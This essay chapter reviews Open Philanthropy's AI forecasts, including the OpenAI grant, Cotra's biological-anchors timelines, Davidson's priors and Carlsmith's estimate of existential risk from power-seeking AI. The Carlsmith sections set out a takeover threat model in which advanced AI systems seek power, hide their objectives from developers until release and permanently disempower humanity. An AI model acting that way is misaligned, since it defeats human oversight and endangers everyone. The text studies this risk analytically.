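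Karnofsky described the change differently some years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He attributed more than half of the change to having thought about the subject for longer and knowing more about what people could do, and nearly half to progress in AI. But Patel had asked about the whole period since 2014, which included several years of progress after Karnofsky wrote the earlier account.

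### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, spread evenly over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed a broader partnership. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it justified the grant by the influence it expected to gain.

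The reasoning depended on a scenario in which transformative AI arrived "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)", which was when Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most. It thought OpenAI would then quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on safety. A funder could accept this argument while thinking the scenario unlikely, as long as it expected its money to make the most difference there. The phrase "sooner than expected" suggests that the staff expected a later date, but the page gives no median or probability.

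On the page, Open Philanthropy again said it expected AI to be good for society on the whole, with some risk from unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. It did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or how much the grant might reduce that chance. It had initially disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some breakthroughs secure might turn out to be safer, but by the time of the grant it knew of no clear disagreement.

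The grant was very large for the field. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. MIRI received $500,000 in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records a further $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI was to receive over the same period. Hoffman argued that OpenAI mainly gained endorsement as a safety project, since it did not appear to need the money.

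Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, one of the three advisers behind the 10% estimate, now worked there. He and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. So the people who had helped persuade Karnofsky that transformative AI might come soon had close ties to an organisation that would matter most if it did. Karnofsky had warned of an "echo chamber" in 2016, and this grant illustrates why outsiders might worry about one.

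OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four directors a little over two years after its founding. When Patel later asked about the grant, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, all else being equal. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force overall, though he called the question highly debatable. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place.

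He also distinguished the effects of OpenAI from those of the grant, which had given Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions. This is the right distinction for judging the grant, but he did not name a decision that the board seat had changed. Open Philanthropy's questions for follow-up had included whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities.

### Public caution and private dates

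Open Philanthropy's public wording about dates in these years was often vaguer than its 10% estimate. It wrote on its AI risk web page that machines might outperform people in nearly all intellectual domains in "the coming decades". In a talk transcribed in GiveWell's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), Karnofsky told donors that "we have no idea when this might happen". He saw a decent chance that it would happen "within our lifetimes", which for most of the audience meant a period much longer than twenty years. The organisation's 2019 note only repeated the 10% minimum.

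People close to the organisation have since recalled that some private estimates were considerably shorter. Most of these recollections date from December 2025, when Yudkowsky asked in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) for evidence against his view that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been badly wrong. The people who replied were looking back seven or eight years, during a dispute over who had been right.

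The philosopher William MacAskill recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AGI might be only five years away, largely because they expected great gains from making systems bigger. He said the success of AlphaGo, and later AlphaZero, had also alarmed people. MacAskill thought the researchers had been right about the direction of progress but had overestimated its speed. He wrote that many other people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years, but he did not name the advisers.

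In 2017 Toby Ord asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though not Bostrom, to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each future year. They did not see one another's curves during the exercise. According to Ord's written records, the eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle value was 2034. Ord's own median was 2034, two years later than MacAskill's recollection of it implied.

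Six of the eight therefore thought AGI more likely than not by 2036. Karnofsky had given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, a looser condition, by the same year. The Oxford group was not part of Open Philanthropy, though its institute received grants from it, and eight people at an institute concerned with such risks are a small and unrepresentative sample. But their answers show that much shorter timelines were a respectable view among people Open Philanthropy funded.

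A blog post written much closer to the events, by someone outside Open Philanthropy, also supports this. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* describes how its writer's timelines shortened between 2016 and 2018, from a vague 25 to 100 years to thinking ten years was plausible.

The most suggestive recollection, and the hardest to check, comes from an unnamed commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who described a private talk in 2018. The hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The commenter believed that this secrecy had significantly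 affected what Open Philanthropy signalled in public, but gave no dates or probabilities from the talk and did not say that the hosts were on its staff.

In 2016, Karnofsky had given a different reason for caution, which was his worry that alarming publicity would lead to premature regulation and make AI researchers hostile to the subject. Either motive could make someone reluctant to publicise an early date, but only the 2018 account suggests that anyone deliberately withheld such a date.

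In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter who was evidently Karnofsky said he had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He recalled spending significant time on what it should do if only ten, five or even three years remained. If so, the organisation was planning for dates well before 2036, though it may not have thought them likely.

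## 2020-2021: forecasts with a median around mid-century

Outsiders could examine each part of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, unlike Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, which depended on private conversations they could not check. Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, according to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), starting three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 and ending a month after it released the much larger GPT-3. The draft, which she posted in September 2020, came out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and ran to over 200 pages with its appendices.

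Her method, biological anchors, forecasts the arrival of transformative AI from the computation needed to train it. Cotra estimated how many FLOP a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how far algorithmic progress would lower that requirement, and how far falling hardware prices and growing budgets would raise the number of FLOP a developer could afford. The forecast for a given year is the probability that a developer could afford the required FLOP by then. She published the code and a template spreadsheet with the draft, so readers could change her inputs and get a different date.

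### Six quantities from biology

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used biology, which had already produced human intelligence, to estimate the compute needed to train one. She chose six quantities, used each to build a wide probability distribution over the required FLOP, and weighted each distribution by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What training is compared with | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
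|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A roughly brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same brain-sized network, with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
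| Neural network, long tasks | The same network, with tasks of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

For comparison, the most computation-hungry training run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, and used about 10²³ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that an intelligent person needs about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. She then multiplied this by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get 10²⁷ FLOP.

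Her main reason for that factor was that machines learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to learn. Christiano had also briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human ones tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought this was a fair analogy for training.

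Cotra also adjusted for the fact that no company had yet built a transformative model. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and she reasoned that if a few more orders of magnitude were enough, some rich company would probably have built a transformative model already, or at least something very profitable. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, discounting higher values less. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median to 10²⁸. It removed about 10% of the distribution for short tasks and barely changed the others. Even after this adjustment, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, because it implied that investors had badly mispriced AI companies.

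The three neural-network anchors together carry 65% of the weight. They share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", meaning a second of experience at human speed. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less sophisticated design.
- P is the number of parameters, the values a network adjusts as it learns. She centred it on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.
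- K × P^α is the number of training examples, which she extrapolated from existing networks. With α at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.
- H is the "effective horizon length", the subjective time that has to pass before a developer can tell whether one version of the model does better than another.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that runs a research programme might get none for years. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, and her three categories cover one second to 32 years, a billion-fold range. Moving from short tasks to long ones raises the median requirement ten-million-fold.

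She saw good reasons to expect that training with short horizons could achieve a lot. Networks trained on short tasks, with methods close to those of 2020, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service and routine programming. People might also break a long task into brief steps of reasoning, or reward a model for actions that they expect to help later. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty.

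The case for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn. Cotra thought that to transform the economy by itself, a single model would need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. The usual training algorithm is much less efficient than that and had improved little in decades, so developers would probably have to train a model that learns how to learn. Animals evolved this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of subjective time.

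Small changes in how the two arguments combine greatly change the effective horizon. Cotra sketched a case in which the shortest tasks take a fixed share of the training data, slightly longer tasks take the same share of what remains, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She found that people she talked to often disagreed about timelines because they had different intuitions on this point. She began the project leaning towards thinking that long tasks would account for most of the training computation, and ended it very uncertain.

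The evolution anchor gives an approximate upper bound on the computation needed. The first animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. She expected developers to need less, because natural selection works on noisy signals and on populations far larger than the task requires. On these figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first jellyfish-like animals. She therefore gave a 90% probability that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough.

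Cotra was more sceptical of the genome anchor, which keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to about 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Nobody knew how to design a network that did so much with so few parameters. If the anchor were right, a few million dollars should also have been enough to produce a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game about as fast as a person, but no such model existed in 2020.

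The weights are judgements, as Cotra said. She could defend the 90% figure for evolution with some confidence, but thought a reasonable person might go as low as 75%. She gave 80% to the long-task anchor or something requiring less compute, but could see how someone might put it closer to a third. Her date depends heavily on the weights she chose, because the three anchors requiring the least compute have 35% of the weight and medium tasks have 30%, which puts the median of the combined distribution among the medium-task values.

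In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, from April 2020, David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, had objected mainly to the draft's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. A weighted mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, only one of which is right, so it stays as wide as the disagreement between them. If they are instead noisy measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would combine them into a single narrower estimate and give more weight to the more precise ones. Cotra's mixture is more cautious, and probably the better choice when the anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, but the width of her forecast partly reflects how many different hypotheses she included.

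### When the two lines meet

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every two and a half years. She assumed that the budget for the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double about every two years until it reached 1% of a leading economy's GDP, then grow with the economy at about 3% a year. She also assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement under each anchor, up to a limit.

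The figures below use the medium-task anchor to show how such rates produce a date. They start from the anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and assume, for illustration, that this requirement halves every three years from 2020 and that GDP was $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | FLOP a developer can afford | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³³ |
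| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2047 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | $470 billion | 8 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ |

In this calculation, a developer in 2025 falls short of the required compute by a factor of more than ten million, and the gap closes by 2047. The same calculation has a developer able to afford the median of the lifetime anchor in 2028. Cotra's model repeats the calculation for every value in every distribution and adds up the results by weight. At these rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of ten every three or four years, so a forecast can be wrong about the requirement by a factor of 100 and still miss the date by less than a decade.

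Some forecasters expected slower growth than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with answers from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests. Their median forecast was that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, and they expected the largest training run up to about 2025 to cost $35 million, compared with Cotra's $1 billion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, growth later exceeded even her assumptions.

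The model gave these probabilities that the computation for a transformative model would be affordable:

| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% |
| 2036 | 17% |
| 2053 | 50% |
| 2100 | 78% |

The most likely individual years are 2038 to 2045, each with a probability of only a little over 2%. Part of the 22% probability that transformative AI isn't developed by 2100 comes from the 10% weight on "none of these". Cotra assumed that if the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor, nobody would develop transformative AI before 2100. This is conservative because it rules out a completely different route.

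These are probabilities of being able to pay for the training. In 2022, Cotra summarised the exercise as giving about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which she said had been close to her overall view. Her figure for 2036 is slightly lower than the model's and her median slightly earlier, which fits her view that the model's probabilities were too high for the near future and too low for the distant future. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists 18% for 2036, which is closer to the model's output than to her recollection. A difference of two or three points hardly matters, particularly as she said that her own probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot".

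### A forecast from the history of trying

Cotra's forecast requires detailed claims about brains, networks and hardware. In March 2021 Tom Davidson published *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a forecast that avoids nearly all of them. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort had gone into it, and that no one had yet succeeded.

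The method treats the effort as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, which is their estimate of that chance before any trials, and lowers the estimate after each failure. In the simplest version, a first-trial probability of 1/N becomes 1/(N + n) after n failures. Open Philanthropy calls this an "outside view" because the starting value comes from how other technologies have developed, not from technical arguments about AI.

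If each calendar year since the field was founded in 1956 counts as a trial, and the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, then the 64 failures by the end of 2020 lower the chance of AGI in the next year to 1 in 364. The cumulative chance is about 4% over the sixteen years to 2036 and about 18% by 2100. These results depend heavily on the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for this kind of problem, sets it at one half. That gives about 20% by 2036, but it assumes that the field's founders had an even chance of building AGI in their first year.

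Counting trials by calendar year also gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people worked on AI in 2020 and used vastly more computation. Counting by research effort or computation puts more trials in the near future, because both have been growing fast. Davidson's central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. They exceed the calendar-year illustration most in the early years, as expected if investment grows quickly at first and more slowly later.

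Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts differ by a factor of about two for 2036, but for 2100 Cotra's model gives 78% and Davidson's gives 20%. A reader therefore needs few technical beliefs to take a near arrival seriously, but needs a specific reason to think that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, such as something like Cotra's claim that enough computation would be sufficient to produce it.

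Other staff reports supported particular steps. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated the brain's computation using four methods and drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Cotra's neural-network anchors are especially sensitive to this estimate because a larger model also needs more training examples. Raising the estimate tenfold raises the training requirement about a hundredfold, which delays the forecast date by roughly five to nine years at the rates above. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examined whether growth on the scale in Cotra's definition is too far outside experience to take seriously. The richest economies have grown at about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson found it plausible that the rate could be ten times higher by 2100 if AI could replace human workers in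 most jobs. He concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, though this doesn't indicate when it would arrive.

### Karnofsky's summary for the public

In *AI Timelines*, published on his blog in 2021, Karnofsky combined this research into three estimates: a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He gave no ranges, and he used his own looser definition of transformative AI rather than Cotra's condition about growth.

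He set his estimates beside the ones he had drawn on:

| Source | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% by 2060 | 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | 50% by 2060 | about 67% |

Karnofsky's view is close to the survey and to Cotra's model, but far from Davidson's priors for dates after 2036. He used those priors to answer an objection about the burden of proof, that so dramatic a prediction deserves a tiny probability unless the evidence is overwhelming. Davidson's figures suggest that the starting probability isn't tiny. Karnofsky also conceded that survey respondents gave much later dates when the question was phrased slightly differently, though only a minority were asked that version.

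Karnofsky's figure for 2036 had barely changed since 2016, but five of the original twenty years had passed without transformative AI. He still gave more than 10% to the remaining fifteen. If his estimate had been exactly 10% both times, the implied chance per year would have risen by about a third. Because he stated only a minimum each time, it is unclear how much his actual estimate changed. More importantly, he added a median of about 2060, roughly ten years later than Cotra's.

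Open Philanthropy had sent Cotra's report to machine-learning researchers for review, Davidson's growth report to economists, and Davidson's report on priors to academics who study probability. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, and Karnofsky did not claim that experts agreed with him, but he saw no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus. He thought there was no clear consensus because no field studied AI timelines. AI researchers didn't seem to be thinking hard about the question, and he compared relying on them alone to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

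He accepted a sceptic's complaint that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but rejected the conclusion that everyone should wait for a mature field to form, because by then it might be too late to act, and because a hypothesis that people ignore never attracts the critics who could refute it. He described the reports partly as an attempt to state the case clearly enough for someone to find a fatal flaw, and said he believed it more strongly after the reviews. Surviving review is decent evidence against an obvious mistake but weaker evidence for the numbers, since Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews and a reviewer can find every step defensible without sharing the final probability.

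### Whether the anchors bind

In a long essay in December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that basing AI timelines on biology was fatally flawed. He said brains and machines use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much an AI will need from how much a brain needs. If he is right, even careful estimates of the computation used in a lifetime or by evolution don't help predict when AI will arrive.

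Yudkowsky also objected to how Cotra's model treats algorithms. The model assumes that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a task at a steady rate, but he thought that real advances often make something possible that no affordable amount of computation would have achieved before. In Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, Yudkowsky challenges anyone who believes in a steady rate to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the technology of 2006, when researchers were just starting to publish ways of training networks with many layers. A factor of 8 to 16 over the decade before AlphaGo means that the computation needed halves about every two and a half to three years, much like the rate in the worked example above. If a new paradigm on that scale still lay ahead, the amount of computation needed to reach transformative AI with 2020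 methods would be irrelevant.

Yudkowsky also pointed to "Platt's law", the joke that forecasters always put powerful AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was thirty years after her report. Muehlhauser had raised a similar worry about expert surveys in 2015. It applies less to Cotra's forecast, because she published the inputs behind her date, so anyone could see which ones would have to change to move it.

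Karnofsky answered the same month in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He called the method the biggest influence on his timelines that did not depend on trusting other people. He sympathised with parts of the essay, but thought most of it attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had not predicted that developers would copy the brain or train one enormous model with 2020 algorithms, and she had not treated the date when training would become affordable as her overall forecast.

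In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky also agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had described to him. Treating the method as a bound answers the objection about new paradigms fairly well. If computation on the scale of evolution becomes affordable, it is hard to be confident that no method of using it will work, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he also expected AI sooner. But a bound gives much less support to the median of 2050, which people remembered.

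It also does not show that brain computation is the right measure. All of Cotra's anchors convert what neurons do into FLOP, and most assume that a transformative model will need about as much computation as a brain, within a modest factor. She based this largely on Christiano's comparison of technologies with nature, in which human devices used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their biological counterparts. If engineers and evolution tend to differ by a similar factor across many unrelated products, it is reasonable to expect something similar for intelligence, even though they work by completely different mechanisms.

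Alexander reviewed the exchange in *Biological Anchors*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and took a position somewhere between the two sides. He accepted that natural and artificial products usually have efficiencies within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and that computation drives AI progress fairly reliably. Given both assumptions, he wrote of Cotra's report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". This is a weak endorsement, but it still differs from Yudkowsky's objection, which at full strength would require an update of zero.

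The safety researcher who quoted that verdict in a comment on Yudkowsky's later post agreed with it, but acknowledged that Christiano's eight-page comparison offers only thin support. He wanted a precise rule for choosing what to measure, many more examples, and a check on whether the gap between human and natural products looked the same in 1950 or 2000 as it does now. He also asked why one should compare the sizes of a brain and a network instead of the computation each uses to learn. That choice changes the forecast by decades, because comparing size leads to the neural-network anchors, which pushed Cotra's median to the middle of the century. Comparing the computation used to learn leads to her lifetime anchor, which has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP and implies a date in the late 2020s at the rates above.

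Another commenter questioned whether a poor argument should move anyone very far, even if it is the best available. He argued that spelling out one unlikely model in detail barely changes the overall distribution. The researcher replied that the alternative was intuition about how far away AGI felt, and that he trusted biological anchors more. Yudkowsky conceded in his essay that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, but he did not publish a distribution of his own to compare with the one from biological anchors.

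## 2021-2022: the first published numbers for catastrophic risk

Karnofsky described the dangers of AI in 2016 without putting a number on them. In April 2021, his colleague Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by 2070, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but when he posted it for comment, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he said it gave his own rough and unstable views, not the organisation's.

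Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Extinction would qualify, and he thought permanently losing control of the world to AI would too. He left out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, so the 5% covers only part of the danger from AI. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

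### Six premises

The report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith worries that an APS system with a faulty objective might try to take power from people and keep it, because power helps with almost any objective.

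He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones above it were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
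| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% is a timeline estimate based on his own view of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's recent research. He didn't argue for it in the report. He expected there to be incentives to build systems with planning and strategic awareness because these abilities would be useful for many tasks, but he allowed that collections of specialised programs might do the same tasks.

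He was least sure about the premise on alignment. Developers in 2021 selected systems by measuring their behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would avoid seeking power in all circumstances, but it only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers might manage that by limiting what it can do, watching it closely and training hard against visible power-seeking. A system could hide its objectives until after release, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it.

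A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give warning before damage reached that scale, and he thought companies would have strong reasons to prevent it. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest. Even after such damage, he thought people would more likely than not keep or regain control.

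He said he would probably raise the total by a percentage point or two to include power-seeking catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, he got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also had general doubts, because the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and because the people he discussed it with most were his friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about it.

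### The revision of May 2022

A year later Carlsmith added a note to the report saying, without giving reasons, that his estimate had risen above 10%. He explained the change the following year in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023), where he wrote that he had realised fairly soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low.

His reason was that the 5% estimate seemed to imply too little risk once APS systems existed. If the chance of APS systems is 65% and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the chance of catastrophe given APS systems is 5/65, or about 8%. Carlsmith tried to imagine facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, perhaps billions of them, and being about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He expected to be much more frightened than that confidence implied, and he thought that if he could foresee the fear, his current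 estimate should already reflect it.

This is unusual evidence, because nothing outside Carlsmith's head had to change. He considered the objection that people with a fear of flying also become more frightened once they board, yet shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash in advance. He called it a judgement call, but trusted his future self more because he would have seen more by then, and because he thought he had so far treated advanced AI as an abstraction.

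The essay also describes a consistency test on which Carlsmith's own revision does badly. A consistent forecaster's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold later. Someone at 5% can therefore expect at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, because a higher chance would put the average above 5%. Carlsmith doubted that he had seen enough surprising evidence in a year to justify more than doubling his figure. He wrote that "maybe" he had, but that he may also simply have been wrong in 2021.

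A shorter timeline alone can't account for the change. If he had raised his 2021 estimate of the chance of APS systems by 2070 from 65% to 100% and changed nothing else, the total risk would have risen only to 8%. To get above 10%, he must have come to think such systems were more dangerous. If he kept the 65%, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe given APS systems roughly doubled, to more than 15%.

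### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Products of many probabilities shrink quickly. A forecaster who gives each of six premises 80% ends up at 26%, although every step looked likely. The "multiple-stage fallacy", a name Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky, is the mistake of reaching a low number this way because of how one has cut up the question. Carlsmith set out three ways it could happen to him:

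- A forecaster may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true, and so treat related events as more independent than they are.
- People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pulls the product down.
- The catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false.

The premise about humanity losing power shows how the first of these works. To estimate its probability, a forecaster has to assume that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, that companies have released the dangerous ones anyway, and that the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Someone who keeps all of that in mind might well put the chance of humanity losing power above 40%. Raising that estimate from 40% to 70% brings the total risk to 9%.

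Small changes in every premise do as much. If each of the first five probabilities goes up by 10 percentage points and the last stays at 95%, the calculation becomes

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

None of these changes takes the total above 6.5% by itself, but together they more than double it. Raising each of the five numbers by 5 points instead gives 8%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to its inputs. To show that it is also biased, the critics need evidence about how people assign such probabilities that shows forecasters tend to err in the same direction at every step.

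In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one critic argued from the report's conclusion that its method must be flawed. He thought the world looked like one in which AI would cause a catastrophe by 2070, and that if so, a long and careful study should not leave its author about 94% confident that it wouldn't. Another commenter defended breaking the question into steps, saying that good forecasters often do this because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

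Carlsmith took the worry seriously but still thought claims should be split up. An argument that needs several things to be true still needs them when a forecaster states it in one sentence, and the short version may hide how much has to be true. He also tried a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he had grown used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

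He also told the critic that he didn't think catastrophes outside the premises made up more than, say, half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, but the report had allowed only a percentage point or two for them. Mostly he wanted critics to tell him which premise he had wrong. He doubted that anyone who accepted his six probabilities would still reject the overall estimate.

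### What the reviewers estimated

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters, AI safety researchers and others to review the draft and give their own probabilities, and published twelve of the reviews. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, was among the most worried. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praised the report as clear and well reasoned, but he expected advanced AI considerably sooner and thought its risk estimate was far too low. He also found it more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Six such conditions at 80% each would put the chance of survival, rather than catastrophe, at 26%. Carlsmith's appendix has a version in positive terms, but it only negates the same six premises, so it doesn't resolve this objection.

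At the other end, the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called even that too generous. He also doubted that anyone could usefully estimate the risk. The report rests on the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes it in the strong form that the argument for catastrophe needs. He co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, the Oxford University Press collection for which Carlsmith prepared a *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

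Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had commented on an earlier stage of the project, reached an estimate close to Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then corrected to about 4%. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies.

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by 21 superforecasters. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

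| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
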